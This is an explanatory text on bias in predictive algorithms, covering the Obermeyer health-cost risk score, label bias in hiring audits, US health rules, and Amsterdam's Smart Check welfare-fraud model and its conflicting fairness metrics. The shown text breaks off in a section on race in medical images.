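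*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these scores. The researchers had the model's inputs, label and scores, along with data on the patients' later health, a combination outside researchers rarely get. The manufacturer had left out race, but the model used a year of each patient's own insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It predicted the patient's total medical costs in the following year, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need.

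Crime reports are an incomplete record of crime. Insurers record medical costs almost perfectly, but costs reflect the care someone received, which can differ from the care they need.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 described themselves as Black and 43,539 as White with no other race or ethnicity. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, it sent the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit.

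At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher systolic blood pressure, by 5.7 mmHg, and higher HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, by 0.6 percentage points. Based on other medical research, Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that these correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

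A simulation translated the gap into places on the programme. The researchers replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The paper's abstract calls this "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which is easy to misread as the share of Black patients who get help.)

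The 46.5% figure measures the size of the gap and does not predict whom a better model would select. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year after the model's input data, so no model could have used them to score patients. It also only replaced White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, so very sick White patients below the cut-off stayed there.

### How an accurate prediction understated need

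Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

The study could not determine why less money was spent on Black patients, but it reviews likely reasons. Even insured patients may lack transport or child care, or be unable to take time off work. Patients' trust in doctors and doctors' attitudes may also matter. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

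As a simplified example, suppose an insurer spends $2,000 a year per illness on patients in group A and $1,500 on patients in group B, and each patient's costs stay the same from year to year. A model can then predict each patient's cost perfectly from the previous year's, without any data on group membership.

| Illnesses | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
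| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

If the programme accepts everyone with a score of at least $6,000, patients in group A must have three illnesses to get in, and patients in group B must have four. More accurate cost predictions would not help, because the predictions are already perfect.

### Calibration depends on the outcome

Whether a score is calibrated by group depends on which outcome the auditor compares it with. In the example, a score of $6,000 means a cost of $6,000 in both groups. The number of illnesses it corresponds to is

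group A: $6,000 / $2,000 = 3

group B: $6,000 / $1,500 = 4

The score could be calibrated against both cost and illness only if the insurer spent the same amount per illness on each group.

The real score showed the same conflict.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentile of the score | 52 | 50 |
| Actual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
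| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Costs at equal scores differed by only 3% to 4% between groups, so an auditor who checked the score against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found little wrong.

Demographic parity would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, measured in patient-years, but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. The adverse impact ratio was therefore about

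(17.7 / 11.9) / (82.3 / 88.1) ≈ 1.6

Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for White patients. The ratio suggests that the score favoured Black patients, but it does not account for this difference in health.

Equal opportunity compares only people who merit a place, so the auditor has to define merit. If merit means costing at least $6,000 a year, the programme in the example accepts everyone in both groups who merits a place. If it means having at least three illnesses, the programme accepts all such patients in group A but rejects those in group B with exactly three.

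### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs, again without race, but different labels. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

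| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring group. Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained on, but only by a fairly small margin. A poor label is hard to notice partly because a model trained on cost also finds many sick people.

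Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have given 26.9%. In the Dutch student-grant checks, by contrast, the gap grew much larger when staff chose from the list.

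The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include similar improvements in a later version of the product. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes that the study did not name the manufacturer, and that eight top US health insurers and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment.

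### Whether deleting inputs would have helped

Deleting the inputs that were proxies for race, as a reviewer unaware of the label problem might have done, could have made the disparity worse, because some of the inputs that differed most between the groups were illnesses. Uncomplicated diabetes appeared in 22% of Black patients' records and 8% of White patients', and hypertension in 44% and 29%. Deleting these diagnoses would have removed evidence that Black patients needed care.

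Deleting inputs can help if the reason is their relationship to the label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when a model that predicts the wrong outcome does better with less information. Suppose a hospital already knows a patient's diagnoses and is considering whether to include past spending as well. Leaving it out improves predictions of illness if, among patients with the same diagnoses, past spending has

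- a positive correlation with future cost, and
- a zero or negative correlation with future illness.

They prove this for models that are linear in the input in question. Past spending then improves the prediction of cost but pushes the prediction of illness in the wrong direction. The usual advice to include more information still holds if the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise.

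In the two-group example, suppose the model's only input were the number of illnesses each patient had. It would predict the same cost for everyone with four illnesses, so ranking patients by predicted cost would rank them by number of illnesses.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea with two models that predicted cost. They used synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released in place of real ones to protect patients' privacy, and which still showed the disparity. One model used 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, while the other used only the 128 inputs about current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients.

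This is good evidence that dropping inputs can reduce the harm from a bad label, but it does not show how much the commercial score would have improved. The larger model, unlike the commercial one, included race, and the comparison does not separate the effect of race from that of past spending. Even a cost model based only on diagnoses gives more weight to illnesses that are expensive to treat, and a diagnosis appears in the claims only if the patient has seen a doctor. A hospital with reliable data on illness would usually do better to predict illness directly.

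### The case for predicting cost

Cost is a reasonable target for some purposes. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs to know what its patients will cost, even if they receive less care than they need. Saving money is also one aim of care management, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that patients with the highest future costs could plausibly benefit most from it. The manufacturer was following normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar models.

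This defence is weaker when the score determines who gets extra care. Evidence on these programmes suggests that they do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Even an insurer interested only in money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs. A model that did so identified more of those costs than the total-cost model (21.5% against 18.7%) and raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. It would be a less discriminatory alternative that also serves this business need better.

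Illness is an imperfect target too, because the sickest patients may not be the ones the programme helps most. Ideally, the model would predict how much the programme would help each patient. The number of recorded conditions also depends on access to doctors. Black patients in the sample were sicker than White patients but had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9), so some of their illnesses may have gone unrecorded. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the study found.

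### When an auditor relies on biased labels

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the problem because they had medical records to compare with the costs. Auditors often have only the label the developer used, such as a caseworker's past judgement or an employer's decision to interview someone. In *The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), Sariola, Button and colleagues tested what happens when an auditor treats such labels as correct.

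They used an audit study, in which researchers send fictitious applications that differ in a protected attribute but are otherwise comparable. An earlier team had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities and recorded which résumés received a callback. The fictitious applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups. Their callback rate was 14%, compared with 19% for the young applicants. Since the résumés were comparable by design, the difference is good evidence of age discrimination.

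The researchers trained models to imitate the employers' decisions and had each model select the top 16% of applicants. Age was among the inputs, so the experiment did not test unawareness. They then measured the false positive rate, which here is the share of applicants with no callback in the data whom the model selected. Being selected is an advantage, so a higher rate for young applicants means the model favours them.

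A common fairness method is to equalise the groups' callback rates in the training data. The researchers did this by randomly deleting older applicants who had not received a callback. They tested the resulting model first against the employers' decisions and then against repaired labels. To repair the labels, they took callbacks away from some young applicants and gave callbacks to some older ones until the rates were equal. They chose which labels to change by estimating how much being young would raise each applicant's chance of a callback.

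| Training data | Labels used for testing | Young rate minus older rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 points |
| Callback rates equalised | Original | −3.1 points |
| Callback rates equalised | Repaired | +4.2 points |
| Labels repaired | Repaired | +1.7 points |

These figures are for a random forest. Equalising the callback rates seemed to slightly overcorrect the bias when measured against the employers' decisions, but the model still favoured young applicants when measured against the repaired labels. A neural network trained on the equalised data had a gap of 9.5 points with the repaired labels.

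A hypothetical example from the paper shows why the result can change so much. Suppose employers called back neither 100 young applicants nor 100 older ones, and a model selects 30 of the young applicants and 20 of the older ones. The gap in false positive rates is 10 points. Now suppose that 20 other young applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and that the model selected 15 of them. They should count as false positives. Similarly, 20 of the older applicants should have received callbacks, and the model selected 15 of those, so they should no longer count. The corrected rates are

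young: (30 + 15) / (100 + 20) = 37.5%

older: (20 − 15) / (100 − 20) = 6.3%

The gap is really 31 points. The biased labels had counted some of the model's favouritism towards young applicants as correct decisions.

The error grew when the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data. The random forest trained on equalised data then appeared to favour older applicants by 3.8 points, but favoured young ones by 13.3 points under the repaired labels. In another version, the researchers made speaking Spanish, which employers valued, a proxy for age by having 90% of young applicants and 10% of older ones speak it. For the neural network, the two tests gave −11 and +27 points.

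The sizes of these gaps are less certain than their direction. An audit study shows roughly how many decisions age affected, but not which ones, so the repair depends on a model's estimates. The published procedure also gives callbacks to the rejected older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, although its stated aim implies the largest, which may be a misprint. The study covers only one dataset, and the models were poor at predicting callbacks, with an AUC of about 0.58 for the random forest and 0.59 for the neural network. Still, the results suggest that biased labels can make a gap in error rates appear reversed.

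### Later studies and US health rules

Some later research tries to detect a bad label before a hospital uses the model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* returned to the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as the label. Its method needed only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, to identify the least biased one. This could help a hospital that can collect good health data for only a small sample.

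*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that developers and hospitals should have checked what the cost label measured, and for whom, before using the score, which they could have done by linking claims to clinical records. The paper also recommends regular reports on who enrols, since language and trust can affect who accepts a place even if a programme offers places fairly.

The direction of the gap differs among health scores. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compared scores that predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital. At most hospitals in Maryland, two of the scores had higher false positive rates for Black patients and missed a larger share of the White patients who returned. The gaps varied between hospitals, especially in Florida, so a satisfactory result at one hospital is weak evidence about another. Readmission also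 measures care received, so a low-risk prediction would count as correct for a patient who needed to return but did not.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) addressed such tools in a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in federally funded health programmes. One section of the rule covers "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). Organisations that use these tools must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule on gender identity. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the rest of the rule, including the section on decision tools, remains in force.

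On 23 July 2026, HHS announced the end of disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as part of the evidence for intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI. The cost score would be hard to challenge under the new Title VI rule because the study describes its bias as inadvertent. It is less clear how strictly HHS will apply the Section 1557 duty to a tool with a similar unintended effect.

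Hospitals may also get less information about the tools they buy. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified health software currently have to provide a "model card" describing them. HHS's health technology office has proposed dropping this requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. To avoid repeating the mistake with the cost score, a hospital would at least need to know which label the developer had used.

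## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: past records, base rates and metrics that conflict

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Smart Check predicted whether an application was "worth investigating", a vaguer target than the cost predicted by the American health score. Its labels came from the city's own past investigations.

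To make the model fair, the city tested it for bias, chose a fairness metric, corrected the training data and ran a trial. It also let Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, audit the results. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement was a first. The arrangement had some flaws. For instance, the city could not exactly reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, although the results largely agreed with its internal reports.

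### How Smart Check scored an application

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer the application to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to a city adviser's figures, reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its screening model, Smart Check, to replace the caseworker's first screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that were justified.

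The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier welfare benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or ethnicity. The city also excluded postcodes, because they were a likely proxy for ethnicity, and dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes welfare recipients. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, nevertheless lists personal data, including income, housing situation and each applicant's citizen service number.

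Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

log-odds of "worth investigating" = a + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + … + f₁₅(input 15)

Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs. Staff can look up how much an input, such as an applicant's assets, raised or lowered the score. But the curves do not show which groups tend to have the values that raise the score. A curve for the number of addresses might look sensible to a reviewer who does not know that one group moves house more often than another.

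The model flagged applications with a score above 0.56. An enforcement employee then checked whether each one deserved an investigation, a second employee investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these had the label "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the labelling left room for subjective interpretation.

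### Four comparisons of the same model

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fare worse on the last because a larger share of the flags on them were wrong. Both defenders and critics of the model could therefore cite accurate figures.

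Lighthouse Reports does not state which of its three sets of results these figures describe: those for the training and test data, a trial run on recent applications (the "pre-pilot") or the live pilot. They probably come from the training and test data, where over half of the cases were worth investigating. However, non-Dutch applicants were 1.29 times as likely to be wrongly flagged (17.68 / 13.70), which is also consistent with the 30% gap the city found in the pre-pilot.

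The published percentages are enough to work out each group's base rate. Wrongly flagged people as a share of the group, divided by the false positive rate, gives the share of the group that was not worth investigating:

non-Dutch: 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3%, so the base rate is about 60%

Dutch: 13.70 / 25.86 = 53.0%, so the base rate is about 47%

The rest follows by subtraction. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, the results were as follows.

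| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, missed | 243 | 261 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Not worth investigating, left alone | 226 | 393 |

The true positive rate, the share of cases worth investigating that the model flagged, was 59% for non-Dutch applicants and 44% for Dutch ones. The model was less likely to flag Dutch applicants, whether or not their cases were worth investigating.

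### The identity behind the conflict

These measures cannot vary freely, because they all describe the same four counts. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate, FPR its false positive rate and FDR its false discovery rate. As shares of the whole group,

correct flags = p × TPR

wrong flags = (1 − p) × FPR

Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is FDR / (1 − FDR). Therefore

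(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = FDR / (1 − FDR)

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

The Amsterdam figures fit:

non-Dutch: 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 ≈ 0.44

Dutch: 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 ≈ 0.26

The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants was 1.70 times the Dutch rate. The identity splits that ratio into three factors:

1.70 = 1.67 (base rates) × 0.76 (false discovery rates) × 1.33 (true positive rates)

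Even if both groups had the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate, the difference in base rates would still have made innocent non-Dutch applicants 67% more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch applicants. This breakdown is arithmetic and does not establish a cause, since changing the model could alter the false discovery and true positive rates together.

*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes the usual reason error rates differ between groups. When one cut-off applies to everyone, the group with the higher base rate tends to have more false positives and fewer false negatives. Another possible cause is that the model is worse at telling the cases apart in one group. Correcting the error rates without finding out which cause applies can easily be ineffective.

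### COMPAS and the impossibility theorems

The mathematics became well known through the dispute over COMPAS. On 23 May 2016, ProPublica criticised the tool's false positive rates. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, a claim about false discovery rates. Two papers had explained by the end of October that both sides could be right because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants.

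Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), first posted in October 2016, uses the identity above. If two groups have the same false discovery rate but different base rates, they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. The exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly, since the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. (A model that never flags anyone correctly escapes too, but nobody would want it.)

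Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score, y, in both groups.
- People who do not have it get the same average score, x, in both groups.

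Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1, because the right-hand side becomes 0 / 0 and no longer restricts p.

Both theorems rule out exact equality on all their metrics at once when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but they don't imply that improving one metric always makes another worse. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing the gap in false positive rates "will invariably result in greater bias" by another definition. Suppose better inputs let the model correctly flag 360 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 280 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, while wrongly flagging 95 of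 every 1,000 in each group. Every gap would then shrink, even with the same base rates as before.

| Gap between the groups | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 8.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 4.0 points | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.5 points |
| True positive rate | 15 points | 1 point |

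The trade-off is much harder to avoid if the city keeps the same inputs and only shifts flags from one group to the other. If the model flags fewer non-Dutch applicants, dropping the lowest-risk cases first, their false positive rate falls. Their false discovery rate also falls, and because it was already lower than the rate for Dutch applicants, the gap in false discovery rates widens.

### How the city chose its metric

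The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) helps developers choose a metric with a decision tree. Its questions include whether they trust the labels and whether the model's intervention helps or harms people. The worst mistake is to overlook someone who needs help when the intervention is beneficial, such as a subsidy, and to pick an innocent person when it is harmful, such as a fraud investigation. For harmful interventions, the handbook lists the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged.

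For Smart Check, the city chose the third measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions more than its effect on vulnerable groups. Their reason was sensible, given how much this rate obscured in the two-district example.

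Another advantage of the measure is that the city can calculate it without investigating anyone the model did not flag, because it requires only the size of each group and the number of wrong flags. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also need outcomes for the people who were not flagged, which the auditors of DUO's student-grant checks lacked too.

A random sample of applicants would solve this, but Weerts found several objections in interviews with 14 data professionals in and around the Dutch public sector. Inspectors see little point in checking people who are almost certainly following the rules, and when real violations are rare, the sample has to be very large to contain any.

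The drawback of the city's choice is that the false positive share depends on the base rate:

false positive share = (1 − p) × FPR

If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group, the Dutch level, it would have passed the city's equality test exactly. But at the base rates in the published figures, the false positive rate would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants (13.70 / 40.3) and still 26% for Dutch ones. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would have been about 31% more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch applicant.

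The difference nearly disappears when few applications are worth investigating. With base rates of 7% and 5%, equal false positive shares would mean false positive rates only about 2% apart. The city's measure was therefore a better guide to live applications than to the training data, provided the live base rates were low.

Weerts urges caution with such decision trees, because an organisation must be able to explain why a metric suits its model. Some of the professionals in the study describe the harm in plain language before choosing a formula. Weerts also notes that being selected for a check counts as a disadvantage under Dutch equality law, even if it leads to no penalty. On that view, the city should also have considered the share of each group that the model flagged, shown in the first row of the table.

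### Whether the base rates were real

So far, the 60% and 47% have been taken at face value, but they are shares of the people in the data. If these people were the cases in the training records, earlier staff had chosen whom to examine and then decided how to label them.

Choosing whom to examine can by itself create a difference in base rates. Suppose there are 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 non-Dutch applicants, and 400 in each group have made a serious error. Caseworkers refer Dutch applicants on weaker suspicion than they do non-Dutch applicants.

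| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors among all applicants | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) |
| Investigated | 500 | 640 |
| Serious errors found | 300 | 300 |
| Base rate in the records | 60% | 47% |
| Needlessly investigated | 200 | 340 |

The records would show the same base rates as Amsterdam's figures, even though the two groups were equally honest and careful. A model trained on those records would learn that inputs associated with non-Dutch applicants predict errors. It would then flag more non-Dutch applicants because caseworkers had been harsher towards the Dutch.

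The city's comparison with its own caseworkers gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones (last row of the table). This does not prove the explanation, since a real difference in error rates could also exist.

Labels can also overstate how much fraud a group commits. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with fraud. Weerts points out that a label which mixes honest mistakes with deliberate fraud would count against people who speak little Dutch, who may fill in forms incorrectly more often. That difference would be real if the aim was to find paperwork errors, but it would not show that they commit more fraud.

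The dataset alone can't show which explanation is right. The handbook's decision tree includes a question about whether developers trust the labels, but it also states that for most datasets they can. The city's chosen metric, unlike demographic parity, depends on the labels because calculating it requires someone to decide which flags were wrong.

### Reweighting the training data

In the pre-pilot, the city ran the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and men 14% more likely than women. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

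The city responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the remaining cases.

A standard formula for such weights divides the number of cases expected if nationality and label were unrelated by the actual number. Suppose the data contain 1,000 non-Western and 1,000 Western people, and the investigators labelled 600 of the non-Western group and 470 of the Western group worth investigating. The average is 535 per group, which gives these weights:

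| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western nationality | 535 / 600 = 0.89 | 465 / 400 = 1.16 |
| Western nationality | 535 / 470 = 1.14 | 465 / 530 = 0.88 |

After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 53.5%, so an input that only stands in for nationality no longer helps predict the label. Developers need to know people's nationality to calculate the weights, but the finished model does not use it.

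Reweighting is a reasonable correction if the recorded difference came from how caseworkers selected people, but if the difference was real, it makes the training data inaccurate. Even when the correction is justified, it is crude, because it changes the weight of whole categories and cannot identify which individual labels were wrong.

Reweighting nearly equalized the false positive share, the city's metric, between Western and non-Western applicants, and it made Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city had not tested for disparities by parenthood, and it did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

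Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that treating each group equally does not guarantee equal treatment of people who belong to two of them. For example, suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of migrant women and 20% of Dutch men, but only 10% of migrant men and 10% of Dutch women. If all four groups are the same size, the rate is 15% for women, men, migrants and Dutch people alike, yet migrant women are twice as likely as migrant men to be wrongly flagged.

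The city was satisfied with the model. It stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy.

### The 2023 pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, so this time an investigation could affect the applicant. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the register entry gives April to July.

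The gaps returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, as they had been under the caseworkers.

| More likely to be wrongly flagged | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, pre-pilot | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
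| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model also failed at its main task. It increased the number of investigations instead of reducing it, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

The extra investigations are the easier part to explain. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low, because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. When only the base rate changes, the odds that a score represents change in proportion:

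live odds = odds given by the score × (odds of the live base rate / odds of the training base rate)

A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27. If the base rate was 50% in training and 7% among live applicants, the odds for a live applicant with that score are 1.27 × 0.075 ≈ 0.10, or a chance of about 9%. The actual gap was probably smaller, since the model's flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers'. But the city was clearly using a cut-off suited to a very different population.

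A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found it hard to explain why the gaps reversed.

Chance may account for part of the gap between men and women. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men and 14.6% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 percentage points, so a gap of 2.6 points could easily arise by chance even if the model treated men and women alike. If the rates of wrong flags were higher, the same 22% difference would be stronger evidence of unequal treatment.

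The applicants may also have differed from the people in the older records. Weerts notes that past decisions stop being a good guide when the rules or the population change. A correction tuned to one set of cases can then be too strong or too weak for the next.

A third possibility is that the staff who checked the flags affected the result. A flag counts as wrong only if staff decide that the application did not need investigating. If staff were more willing to dismiss suspicions about Dutch applicants, more of the flags on them would count as wrong, and the model would look biased against them. There is no direct evidence that this happened. The same doubt applies to the city's figures on its caseworkers.

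### Back to the caseworkers

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another 12 months to test and improve the model, but accepted that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It had once projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

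The city was probably right to stop. The model had not reduced investigations or found errors more reliably, so it offered little benefit to justify even an uncertain risk of discrimination. Weerts writes that a selection method is unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group and does not work.

The Participation Council had gone further in March 2022, calling the experiment disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart would rather have the city build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. That model would also make mistakes, which might also be uneven across groups, but people it wrongly flagged would receive an unnecessary offer of help.

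Caseworkers went back to screening applications. By the city's measurements, their errors fell more often on women and Dutch nationals. The pilot did not directly compare the model with caseworkers, because the model had replaced their screening completely. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the project meant choosing to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

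A model applies the same error to every application, and a city can more easily decline to introduce a model than do without staff. These are reasons for caution with the model, but they don't justify leaving the caseworkers unexamined. According to a letter from Gemeente Amsterdam, the city government, the council adopted a motion on 21 December 2023 about how the welfare department treats residents. In it, the council asked, among other things, how the city prevents bias in handling welfare applications. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

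## Medical images and text with identity removed

Amsterdam could keep nationality and postcode out of its welfare model because each had its own column in the data. Images and free text aren't divided into columns like this. A hospital can de-identify a chest X-ray by deleting the patient's name, date of birth and recorded race from the file, but the pixels don't change. Similarly, an employer can black out the name on a job application, but everything else the applicant wrote remains.

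### Race in a chest X-ray

Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and many had assumed the image did not contain that information. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC on chest X-rays was 0.91 to 0.99, even when the images came from hospitals that had supplied no training data. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

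The researchers then looked for a simple explanation. If the networks were inferring race from body size or disease, for example, a model given only that information should predict race about as well as they did.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age (for mammograms) | 0.61 |
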